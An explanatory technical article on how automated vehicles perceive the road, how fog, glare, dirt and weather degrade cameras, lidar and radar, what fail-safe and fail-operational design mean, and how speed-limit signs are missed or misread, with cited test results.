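# Fail-safe design and stress testing of autonomous vehicles under degraded sensing

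## What a driving system must perceive and what failing safely means

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck whose computers steer, brake and accelerate for all or part of a trip. The computers build a picture of the road from cameras, radar (which measures radio echoes) and, in many vehicles, lidar (which measures laser echoes). Fog, low sun, dust, smoke, a dirty lens or a faded road sign can make that picture wrong or incomplete, which is called degraded sensing. Fail-safe design is meant to ensure that such an error, or a broken part, leads to a slowdown, a handover or a controlled stop instead of a crash. Stress testing subjects the design to conditions harder than ordinary driving to find where it fails.

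### One pass of the driving loop

Driving software repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras deliver images as grids of brightness values, and radar and lidar add measurements of distance and motion. Detection software, nearly always a neural network trained on labelled examples, turns this data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead, a parked van or a speed-limit sign, each with a position and usually a confidence score. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. A planner uses the list, the map and the traffic rules to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers now train one network to cover several of these steps, but braking still depends on how the software interprets the sensor data.

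The steps work on different time scales. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, separates "operational" functions, which act within milliseconds (such as correcting the steering or braking for a sudden hazard), from "tactical" ones, which take seconds (such as choosing a lane or a gap in traffic). Stopping at a junction is normally tactical, but it becomes operational if the vehicle detects the sign late.

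Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a branch covers half of the stop sign. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*) to stop at a line *d* metres away. If the software recognises the sign 60 metres from the line, the car needs to brake at 1.6 m/s², which is gentle. At 20 metres it needs 4.8 m/s², hard enough to surprise the driver behind. At 10 metres it needs 9.6 m/s², which is about the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt. These figures exclude the distance the car covers while the software processes the image.

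If the software never recognises the sign, the list has no stop sign on it. The planner computes a smooth path across the junction at 50 km/h. Without the sign, the prediction step may also wrongly assume that crossing cars have to give way. The controller follows the plan exactly and does not brake. Every step after detection has worked correctly on a wrong input, and nothing in the list shows that an entry is missing.

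A driving system can also perceive a hazard that isn't there. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

### Who or what takes over

Whether a missed stop sign leads to a crash depends largely on whether a human is also watching the road. The industry sorts systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and the most important division for degraded sensing is between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the system may steer and control speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time and is the fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the system cannot continue. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human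 supervising the road.

Level 3 is awkward because the person may look away but is still the fallback, and must be ready to drive when the system asks. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which sets out the levels, includes the case where that person does not respond and the vehicle does something like stop in its lane. At Level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. The European regulation defines this as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The ISO/SAE document gives the example of a Level 4 system that still reaches this condition after a catastrophic event, such as a complete power failure. SAE International's *SAE J3016* (2026) states that at Level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

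The ISO/SAE levels specify the roles of the driver and the driving system but do not measure how well either performs them. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under these definitions, and by the same logic a Level 4 label is not evidence that a car can handle fog.

At every level from 1 to 4, a driving system has a limited operating domain (in standards, the operational design domain or ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times in which its developer designs it to drive. Outside that domain, it can't be relied on to drive safely. ISO gives the example of a driver who switches on a highway function in a city, where the vehicle then fails to react to a stop sign.

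ISO also counts the state of the system, including what its sensors can perceive, as part of the operating domain. A car can therefore leave its domain while still on its planned route. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why an ADS might have to abandon a trip. They class local fog banks as a problem inside the operating domain, and a lack of reliable sensor information as a way of reaching its limits. The same fog bank can be both, and the vehicle has to detect the boundary with the sensors that the fog is degrading.

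### Why a moving car cannot simply switch off

Many machines are safe once the power is off, and so are some parts of a car. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, can shut down after a fault and light a warning lamp while the driver carries on. The driving function as a whole cannot shut down this way while the car is moving. At 100 km/h, a car braking firmly at 4 m/s² needs about seven seconds and 97 metres to stop. During that time, some system must still steer, regulate the brakes and keep at least a rough estimate of what lies ahead.

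The field therefore commonly distinguishes between fail-safe and fail-operational systems. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by ending its normal operation and entering a defined safe state, either by stopping or by handing over control. A fail-operational system keeps enough function after the fault to bring the car to a safe stop. Handing over is only safe if somebody is ready to take over, so a fail-safe design that suits driver assistance can be useless in an empty robotaxi.

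Engineers do not agree on the words, though. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature and found one group of authors using "fail-operational" for a system that keeps a core function alive until it reaches a defined state, and another reserving it for a system that carries on in full. Their own scheme is stricter. For any combination of faults *f*, they set *o*(*f*) to 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, to 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and to −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available with the performance of a fault-free system:

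| Term in Stolte and colleagues' scheme | *o*(*f*) | Performance after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | at least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | job stopped, safe state held |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | no safe state |

Many engineers call a car fail-operational if it loses a sensor and uses the remaining ones to drive slowly to the hard shoulder, but Stolte and colleagues call it fail-degraded while it is still moving. It is therefore worth checking what a manufacturer means by "fail-operational" before being reassured by the term.

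Their steering example shows that the term also depends on which part of the car it describes. Two electric motors share the job of turning the wheels, and one develops a fault and stops exerting torque. That motor has failed safely. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only some of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. One part can switch off safely because the others keep working, so a *fail-operational* car usually contains many *fail-safe* components.

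How much function must survive a fault depends on what the car must still do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that after some faults a vehicle must keep driving in a reduced way, while after others it only has to reach a stop, and that these tasks require different capabilities.

The vehicle must also stay safe while it is coming to a stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of methods for handling such emergencies, defines the requirement mathematically as reaching a minimal risk condition in finite time while satisfying the safety constraints throughout. The review notes that a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can itself cause a collision.

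Where the car stops also matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed UN guidance in which the possible end states range from the nearest parking spot to a standstill in the traffic lane, which carry very different risks in fog. Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than society accepts, in which case it is not a safe state. Kröger and Brettin describe the condition as only the least risky state available at the time.

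### Broken parts and parts that fall short

So far, "fault" has had a broad meaning, which two international standards divide. ISO 26262 covers faults in the strict sense, which are abnormal conditions in the electronics or software that can make a part fail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken. Its main concept is the performance insufficiency, a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy. The limit may do no harm for years, until what ISO calls a triggering condition, such as a particular light or a particular sign, activates it.

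A related category is insufficiency of specification, where the developers never specified what the system should do. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that nobody included in the requirements.

Four cases show how the division works:

- **A dead camera** is a fault. A part that used to deliver images has stopped, and ISO 26262 covers it.
- **A dirty lens** is less clear-cut. The camera's electronics work as built and the mud is outside them, so the hazard falls mainly under ISO 21448, which itself mentions a sensor that ice has blocked. But if the mud is there because the washer pump has died, there is a fault in the story too.
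- **Sun glare** is a performance insufficiency. The camera is healthy and the light exceeds what it can handle. The European regulation puts sunlight, fog, rain and missed detections under "operational safety", which concerns hazards without system faults.
- **A faded sign read wrongly** is also a performance insufficiency, this time in the software. The fading is the triggering condition, and the weakness is a classifier that cannot cope with it. The road authority may well be at fault in the everyday sense, but the car is not faulty in the sense of ISO 26262.

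ISO has a separate standard for practical reasons, because engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume the intended function is safe and look for deviations from it, but in glare the intended function itself is the problem. ISO concedes that a classifier that misreads faded signs could also be seen as badly designed, and bad design as a kind of fault.

The remedies differ too. A dead camera stops sending frames, which is easy to notice, and a spare can replace it. A dazzled camera keeps sending correctly formatted frames on schedule, and a spare of the same type pointing the same way would be dazzled by the same sun. A misread sign is worse still, because the image may be usable and the output is an ordinary entry on the list.

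Much of the classical vocabulary of failing safely does not cover these cases. Stolte and colleagues say their fault-tolerance categories assume that developers have already specified the system sufficiently and considered all its technological limits, but for degraded sensing, most of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) finds the same gap in earlier work on fail-operational vehicles, which focused on conventional control systems and duplicate hardware. It proposes two monitors that check the AI-based perception for signs of trouble while the car drives, so that the vehicle can reconfigure itself or begin to stop.

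### Three questions about any system

We can therefore ask separately whether a vehicle in bad conditions perceives the road correctly, whether it detects when its perception has become unreliable, and whether it then acts safely.

Let *p* be the chance that the system misreads a given sign, *d* the chance that it detects the misreading in time, and *a* the chance that it then responds safely. The chance that the system misreads the sign and does not respond safely is *p*(1 − *da*). If detection and response each work nine times in ten, the system still fails to respond safely to 19 per cent of misreadings. If *d* is zero, *a* makes no difference, because the system will not make an emergency stop for an error it has not detected.

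The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating this kind of problem in Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about nine crashes in reduced visibility, defines the alleged defect as a failure of FSD's degradation detection to recognise the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, not as poor camera vision in glare or fog. The warning matters because the driver is the fallback, and in NHTSA's account the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene.

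More sensitive detection would raise *d*, but it would also cause more false alarms on roads the system can see well, and the formula doesn't account for them. In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for details of every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, including any trade-offs Tesla observed.

A driving system can respond to its own uncertainty and still act unsafely. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, which the company describes as Level 4, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The weather was clear. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. Its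 software then prompted a remote assistance worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

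## How weather, light and dirt degrade cameras, lidar and radar

Fog can weaken a lidar echo by 99 per cent while barely weakening a radar echo. Low sun can ruin a camera image but has no effect on radar. These differences come from what each sensor measures, and they are the main reason developers put more than one kind of sensor on a car.

### What each sensor measures

A camera is a passive sensor that relies on light from sources such as the sun, street lamps or headlights. Its lens focuses this light onto millions of pixels, and each pixel records how much reaches it during a short exposure. The image has fine detail and colour but no direct measurement of distance, so software must estimate distance from a single image or by comparing images from two cameras mounted side by side (a stereo pair).

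Lidar supplies its own light by emitting a short infrared laser pulse. It times the echo and computes the distance as *R* = *cτ*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *τ* the round-trip time. An echo from a car 60 metres away arrives after 0.4 microseconds. Pulses in many directions build up a "point cloud" of measured positions. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* also describes a newer, more expensive type that sweeps the laser's frequency to measure each point's distance and its speed towards or away from the sensor.

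Radar emits radio waves, at about 77 GHz in modern cars, and detects their reflections. It measures an object's distance and, from the Doppler shift (the change in frequency that motion causes), how fast the object is approaching or receding.

Cameras, lidar and radar differ greatly in how finely they resolve a scene. In *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues (2025) tested a camera with an angular resolution of 0.02 degrees and a lidar with a resolution of just over 0.1 degrees. At 100 metres, these angles span about 3.5 and 17 centimetres. A radar's angular resolution is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. A radar with a 4-millimetre wavelength and a 10-centimetre antenna has a resolution of about 2.3 degrees, or 4 metres at the same distance, which is wider than a traffic lane.

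### Fog and the loss of contrast

Fog droplets scatter light out of the line between an object and the camera, and scatter daylight into it, so distant objects fade into grey. In uniform fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance *d* as

*C*(*d*) = *C*₀·exp(−*βd*)

where *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air and *β*, the extinction coefficient, measures how quickly the fog removes light per metre. Visibility, *V*, is the distance at which a black object against the horizon fades to the faintest contrast an observer can make out. If that threshold is 2 per cent, then exp(−*βV*) = 0.02, which gives *V* ≈ 3.912/*β*.

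In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, *β* is therefore about 0.039 per metre, and an object 60 metres away keeps about 10 per cent of its contrast. That may be enough to see a black van against a white wall, but if a pedestrian's coat differs from the background by only 20 per cent in clear air, its contrast falls to the 2 per cent threshold at 59 metres. A neural network has no such fixed threshold, and software can stretch the contrast of a foggy image, but this also amplifies the noise.

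*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the World Meteorological Organization uses a threshold of 5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. This makes *V* about 3.0/*β*, so "100 metres" describes thinner fog, in which the object at 60 metres keeps 17 per cent of its contrast. Walz and colleagues also use the 5 per cent threshold. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) uses the constant 3.912 but mislabels it as the 5 per cent value. Two studies of "100-metre fog" may therefore have tested fog of different densities.

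The formula also assumes daylight and even fog, and real scenes can be worse. *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems* (Ritter, 2025) shows a test in fog with 50 to 60 metres of visibility, in which neither the lidar nor an ordinary camera could detect pedestrians about 30 metres away. Under the formula, the pedestrians would keep 10 to 22 per cent of their contrast at that distance. But the scene included a dazzling car headlight, and fog spreads that light across the image.

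### Too much light, and too little

A pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light it receives, up to a limit called its full-well capacity. *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) models any charge above that limit as cut off. Two surfaces bright enough to exceed the limit therefore appear equally white, even if one is twice as bright as the other, and no later processing can recover the difference. A shorter exposure preserves detail in bright areas but loses detail in the shadows to noise.

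A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest details it can record at once. *A DMD-Based Adaptive Modulation Method for High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) extended this range beyond 120 decibels, or about a million to one, by dimming bright regions before their light reached the sensor. The work used a laboratory measuring system that still needs to be faster and smaller for use in the field.

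*DeLux* (2026) distinguishes several ways low sun degrades camera images. Overexposure saturates bright areas and erases the detail in them. Glare lays a haze or rays over the scene, which lowers contrast much as fog does. Lens flare, caused by reflections inside the lens, adds ghosts and streaks that do not exist on the road. According to *PaniCar* (2025), flare can appear even when the sun is just outside the frame, and most earlier work measured its effect on image quality, not whether it makes software miss objects. Dirt, grease and scratches on the glass also cause flare, so a smeared windscreen that does little harm at noon can become a serious problem when the car turns west at sunset.

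Darkness leaves a camera with too little signal. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a production-grade camera and radar on a track under the more varied conditions that Europe's car-safety rating programme introduced for 2026. In the dark, the camera detected the target car much less often and estimated its distance and speed less accurately. The radar performed the same as in daylight.

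### Why fog costs lidar twice

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo weakens by a factor of exp(−2*βR*) on top of the normal loss with distance. In the 100-metre fog above, an object at 60 metres returns about 1 per cent of its clear-air echo.

This calculation assumes that *β* is about the same for the lidar's infrared light as for visible light, which is a reasonable first estimate because most fog droplets are larger than either wavelength. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in fog, puts the droplets at 1 to 40 micrometres, while car lidars work at about 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres. Sources disagree about which of these two infrared wavelengths works better. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* reports that the shorter one lost less performance in fog and rain, while *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that the longer one is less sensitive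 to fog. Both might be right about particular products, since water absorbs more light at 1.55 micrometres but eye-safety limits allow stronger lasers at that wavelength. The 1 per cent figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The lidar that Smith and colleagues used can detect a dark surface, reflecting 10 per cent of the light, at up to 220 metres in clear air, where the echo falls with the square of distance. If detection in fog requires an equally strong echo, the range drops to about 42 metres, the distance at which exp(−2*βR*)/*R*² equals 1/220². The UN rules for automated lane keeping that Ritter lists require a forward detection range of 46 metres at up to 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h.

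Even this estimate is optimistic, because it ignores light reflected by the fog itself. Droplets close to the sensor return strong echoes, and a typical lidar reports only the two or three strongest echoes from each pulse. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) blew artificial fog between a lidar and parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres away and recorded the full returning signal, which commercial lidars normally process and discard. In the hardest conditions, where the vehicles' echoes had fallen below 40 per cent of their clear-air strength, a vehicle's echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9 per cent of the rays that should have hit a vehicle.

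Those conditions are realistic, since uniform fog with 100-metre visibility would leave about 21 per cent of a lidar echo from an object 20 metres away. The missed vehicles often still appeared as weak peaks in the raw signal, so better processing could recover some of them.

Snowflakes and raindrops are larger and further apart than fog droplets, so they tend to produce scattered false points in mid-air. Software that deletes these can also delete a few genuine points from a distant pedestrian. Dust and smoke behave more like fog. A review of vision systems in mining, *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, describes controlled experiments in which dust produced false echoes in front of the real target and began to affect distance measurements once less than 71 to 74 per cent of the light passed through. In dense smoke, position estimates based on lidar alone drift severely, according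 to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025).

### Radar passes through fog but gives a coarse picture

Fog barely weakens 77 GHz radar because the wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is at least a hundred times the diameter of a fog droplet. *FogDrive* therefore adds simulated fog to its camera and lidar data but not to its radar data.

Rain affects radar more because raindrops are often close in size to the radar's wavelength, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). The best outdoor figures come from Smith and colleagues, who ran cameras, lidars and radars for two years at a British weather-research site, facing fixed targets up to 250 metres away. In rain of more than 100 mm/h, about as heavy as Britain gets, and with some hail, the radar echo from a target at 175 metres fell by 20 decibels, which leaves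 1 per cent of its power. They fitted a loss of 0.157 decibels for each mm/h of rain, so 20 mm/h would roughly halve the power returned from that target. Halving the power shortens the radar's range by only about a sixth, because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance.

Radar is robust, but it gives a coarse and sometimes misleading picture. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews newer radars that also measure height, and finds that their points are still sparse and their height measurements limited. Echoes that bounce off other surfaces on the way can create false objects, and interference can hide real ones. The Doppler shift gives only the speed towards or away from the radar, so the motion of a cyclist crossing directly ahead produces almost no shift.

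Radar has trouble with stationary objects. To a moving car, a stopped lorry approaches at the same speed as the road surface, the guard rail and the sign gantry overhead. If the radar can't separate them by angle, the lorry is hard to tell from the gantry, and braking for every such echo would make the car undriveable. Developers can suppress stationary echoes, but this risks suppressing the lorry as well. That risk is serious in fog, where a queue of stopped vehicles is one of the worst hazards and radar is the sensor with the most range left.

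### Measured losses in chambers and on tracks

Walz and colleagues put cars, mannequins and lost cargo in a 200-metre weather chamber in Japan and compared estimated distances with a precise laser survey of the scene. Visibility in the fog ranged from 20 to 200 metres, and rain fell at 30 to 80 mm/h. Each method in the table combines a sensor with a neural network, and the figures are average daytime errors in metres.

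| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour camera | 13.1 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Stereo colour cameras | 5.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| Lidar plus colour camera | 2.8 | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Stereo gated cameras | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 |

The lidar method was among the most accurate in clear air but by far the worst in fog, where its error was 13 times as large because it could not tell fog echoes from echoes off real surfaces. Adding lidar to a camera can therefore make the estimate worse if the software gives the lidar as much weight in fog as in clear air. At night, the stereo cameras' error in fog rose to 19.5 metres, while the lidar method's error hardly changed.

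A gated camera sends out infrared flashes and opens its shutter after a set delay, once the light scattered by nearby fog has passed. Its strong result suggests that unwanted reflections cause much of the trouble in fog, and that a sensor can partly avoid them. Several members of the team had also developed the gated method, so the result warrants some caution. Perez and colleagues describe the use of such cameras in cars as mainly academic so far.

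Smaller road tests give more direct evidence of detection range than distance errors do. In *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, Kim, Park and Kim (2023) drove a car with a 905-nanometre lidar towards 60-centimetre panels made of materials common in Korean road signs. In rain of 30 to 40 mm/h and in fog with 50 metres' visibility, panels covered in retroreflective film, which sends light straight back to its source, kept at least 74 per cent of their lidar points. Bare aluminium and steel panels disappeared from the lidar data at 20 to 30 metres. Lidar tests with reflective targets will therefore give much better results than tests with a pedestrian in a dark coat.

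Counting lidar points can mislead in another way. At the British site, the number of points on the highly reflective targets rose in rain and fog while their brightness fell, probably because the wet surfaces scattered more light.

From two recordings in heavier fog on a Korean test track, Lee estimated *β* at 0.21 to 0.22 per metre and the maximum lidar range at about 17 to 19 metres. Lee calculated the range with the visibility formula, and using the 5 per cent constant would have given about 14 metres. At either range, a car would have to drive very slowly. In an older study, *Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance*, Zhan and Northrop (2021) found that a lidar could still measure its target when visibility was less than six metres. This seems to contradict Lee's estimate, but they worked in an enclosed chamber, and registering a known target there is much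 easier than finding an unexpected obstacle at braking distance.

The weather in such tests may not match its stated intensity. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites measurements at a German rain facility where a nominal 50 mm/h was actually about 31 mm/h. If other facilities have similar errors, some sensors have passed "heavy rain" tests in moderate rain.

### Water and dirt on the sensor itself

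Light and radio waves have to pass through a lens, windscreen or plastic cover as well as the air, and a few drops on that surface can matter more than rain or fog in the air. During a light shower of less than 7 mm/h, Smith and colleagues found that droplets on the camera's window at times blurred the image more than the heaviest rain had earlier that day. All three types of sensor also took time to recover after heavy rain stopped, probably because their windows or the targets were still wet. In one fog, the radar echo kept weakening all morning although visibility stayed about the same, which the team attributes to water collecting on the radar and the targets. So even though radar resists fog in the air, a wet cover may still weaken its signal.

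Drops on a lens bend and smear the light, as *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes in simulating wet cameras. Dirt and insects block part of the view or dim it, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Software can compensate for some of this but cannot restore light that never reached the sensor, so developers also try to keep the glass clean. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews ways to do this, including an ultrasonic device that shakes water off the lens but costs more than 100 euros and serves only one camera.

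Water is the main problem for radar. Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, spread water, dust and mud on a plastic plate like those that cover car radars. The signal passes through the dirt twice, going out and coming back, so a one-way loss of 6 decibels halves the detection range. Dry dust weakened the signal by at most 3 decibels, which by the same rule shortens the range by about 30 per cent (the paper's conclusion gives 10 per cent). Water weakened it by more than 20 decibels where it lay thickest, enough to cut the range to a tenth if it covered the whole antenna. However, the plate was horizontal, and water would run off an upright cover.

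They also placed mud in front of a working radar with a simulated target at 30 metres. Wet mud made from fine dust reduced the returned power by 16.5 decibels, which corresponds to losing about 60 per cent of the range. After ten minutes in a warm oven, the mud reduced it by only 7 decibels. A car's radar may therefore perform worst in the first few minutes after leaving a muddy construction site, then improve without cleaning as the mud dries.

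### Gradual and sudden loss

How quickly sensing degrades matters as much as how far. If fog thickens over half a kilometre, a car at 100 km/h has 18 seconds to detect that its sensing range is shrinking and slow down to match. Spray from a lorry can cover the windscreen and block a camera's view of the road between one frame and the next.

When a car leaves a tunnel, its camera is still set for the dark, so daylight briefly saturates the image while the exposure adjusts. If that takes ten frames at 30 frames per second, a car at 100 km/h travels about 9 metres in the meantime. Software can prepare for this because the map shows where tunnels end. Spray from a lorry is less predictable and can last as long as the car stays behind it. It affects lidar as well as cameras, because the droplets reflect lidar's laser pulses.

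Smoke, dust and patches of fog can have sharp edges, so a single visibility figure describes them poorly. In the parking-lot tests by Ikeda and colleagues, a small patch of fog in front of a vehicle could hide part of it while other rays passed through clear air. A sensor may also give little warning before it fails. Ritter argues that once a lidar shows clutter from fog, it is too late to switch the driving system off, because the car is already inside the fog.

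When a car suddenly loses its view, it has to brake using what it observed a moment earlier, while other vehicles move away from their last known positions. A car braking firmly needs 97 metres to stop from 100 km/h but about 35 from 60 km/h, so slowing down when fog first reduces the view also makes the car safer if the view then disappears.

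## How road signs are missed or misread

Traffic sign recognition finds road signs in camera images, classifies them and determines which apply to the vehicle. An error in any of these steps can leave the car with the wrong rule, even on a clear day with a clean lens. Many production cars only display the detected speed limit on the dashboard, but some also use it to set their speed.

### From image to speed limit

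The software first has to find the sign, using a neural network that scans each camera frame and draws a box around anything that looks like one. A branch, a parked van or wet snow can hide the sign completely, and a distant sign takes up few pixels. At 0.02 degrees per pixel, the resolution of the camera that Walz and colleagues tested in fog, a sign 60 centimetres wide is about 29 pixels across at 60 metres.

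A classifier then compares the contents of the box with the types of sign it can recognise. At that distance, the stroke of a digit 4 centimetres thick is about two pixels wide, so faded paint or a streak of snow on the left side of an 8 can make the classifier read it as a 3. The classifier can also detect a speed limit where there is none. Kia's manual page *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the system may mistake numbers or pictures on other signs for a speed limit, and that it can misread minimum-speed signs.

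One frame is weak evidence, so the software tracks the sign over several frames and combines the results. Electronic signs make this harder because their LEDs flash, though too quickly for people to notice. If the LEDs light up for 2.5 milliseconds in every 10 and the camera exposes each frame for 1 millisecond, about 65 per cent of frames show a blank sign. In other frames, the digits may look dim because the LEDs were lit for only part of the exposure.

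Next, the software must decide whether the sign applies to this lane, at this time and to this type of vehicle. A sign between a motorway and its exit road may apply only to the exit, and a car that obeys it on the motorway may brake sharply in fast traffic. School-zone limits apply only at certain hours. Some lorries have a sticker on the back showing their own maximum speed, and Kia lists signs attached to other vehicles among the causes of error. Tracking can help, because a roadside sign gets steadily closer while a sticker on the lorry ahead stays at about the same distance.

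Some signs set a speed limit without showing a number. In many European countries, the sign with a town's name also marks the start of the urban speed limit. The rating programme Euro NCAP (2025) says in its test protocol for trucks that it wants to encourage systems that recognise more of these "conditional and implicit" limits.

Most systems also compare the camera's reading with a map. The map can supply the limit when snow covers a sign, but it may be out of date, and a satellite-positioning error can place the car on a parallel road. Kia warns of positioning errors and newly opened roads. When the map and camera disagree, no simple rule is always right, because the camera may have mistaken a lorry sticker for a sign or correctly read a temporary roadworks limit that is missing from the map. Driverless cars also have trouble with temporary signs, and missed ramp-closure signs were a factor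 in the robotaxi recalls discussed later.

Finally, the car has to store the speed limit, which stays in force long after the sign has left the camera's view, and clear it when it no longer applies. If a driver turns off an 80 km/h road into a side street with no sign at the corner, a car that simply keeps the last limit it read will go on displaying 80.

### How often production cars show the wrong limit

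The best field evidence comes from intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a driver-assistance function that displays the current speed limit and alerts the driver when it changes. In some cars it also holds the speed to the limit unless the driver overrides it. The European Union has required ISA in all new cars since July 2024. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, a car must pass a 250-mile approval drive on mixed roads, showing the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance and updating the display within two seconds of passing a sign.

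Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles over more than three weeks and recorded whether each displayed the right speed limit whenever the limit changed, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Thatcham did not count delays of up to two seconds as errors.

| Car | Correct, by distance driven | Correct, by changes of limit |
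|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars cleared the EU's 90 per cent threshold, yet the MG got about one change in four wrong. Accuracy by distance can be higher than accuracy by changes because long stretches with one limit make up most of the distance. For example, a 30-mile route might have 27 miles at a single limit, followed by nine zones of a third of a mile each in a town. A system that gets the long stretch right and all nine zones wrong scores 90 per cent by distance and 10 per cent by changes. Counting by changes is more useful for safety because pedestrians are most likely to be in the short zones.

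The size of the errors also matters. A Thatcham engineer told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs, and with country roads where its map data was poorer. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Software could easily filter these out, but it would not catch a 30 mph sign misread as 50, because 50 mph is a real limit.

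The three cars are a small sample, with systems that Thatcham says represent about 10 per cent of those in new cars. Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance in the MG and the BMW's model range as "adequate", using a 60-mile road drive and a test track. If such a drive includes 40 speed limit changes, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time could score from about 80 to 100 per cent by chance. Euro NCAP is now moving to drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

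An error that only changes the display is mostly a nuisance, but it may affect whether drivers keep using the system. In a 2025 survey cited in IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), a draft US test, more than 60 per cent of American drivers said they would accept a system that warned them about speeding, but Thatcham argues that drivers who keep getting wrong limits switch the system off. The risk is greater when the reading controls the car. Euro NCAP (2026) has a category for cruise control that takes its speed from speed-limit information "with or without driver confirmation". Without confirmation, a misread sign can make the car accelerate or brake before anyone has checked the reading.

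Tesla's FSD is also a driver-assistance system, but it steers as well. In July 2026 the Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested it for three days over about 400 kilometres. Its report, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), states that FSD exceeded the limit on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h on those stretches. FSD also displayed the wrong limit in the great majority of 30 km/h zones. In many of them, the car correctly recognised the 30 sign but then showed the driver a limit of 50.

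In those cases, the system had evidently found and classified the sign correctly before the error occurred. An outdated map that overruled the camera would produce this pattern. So would software that ended a zone limit at the next junction, as if it were an ordinary Belgian limit, instead of applying it until a sign marked the end of the zone.

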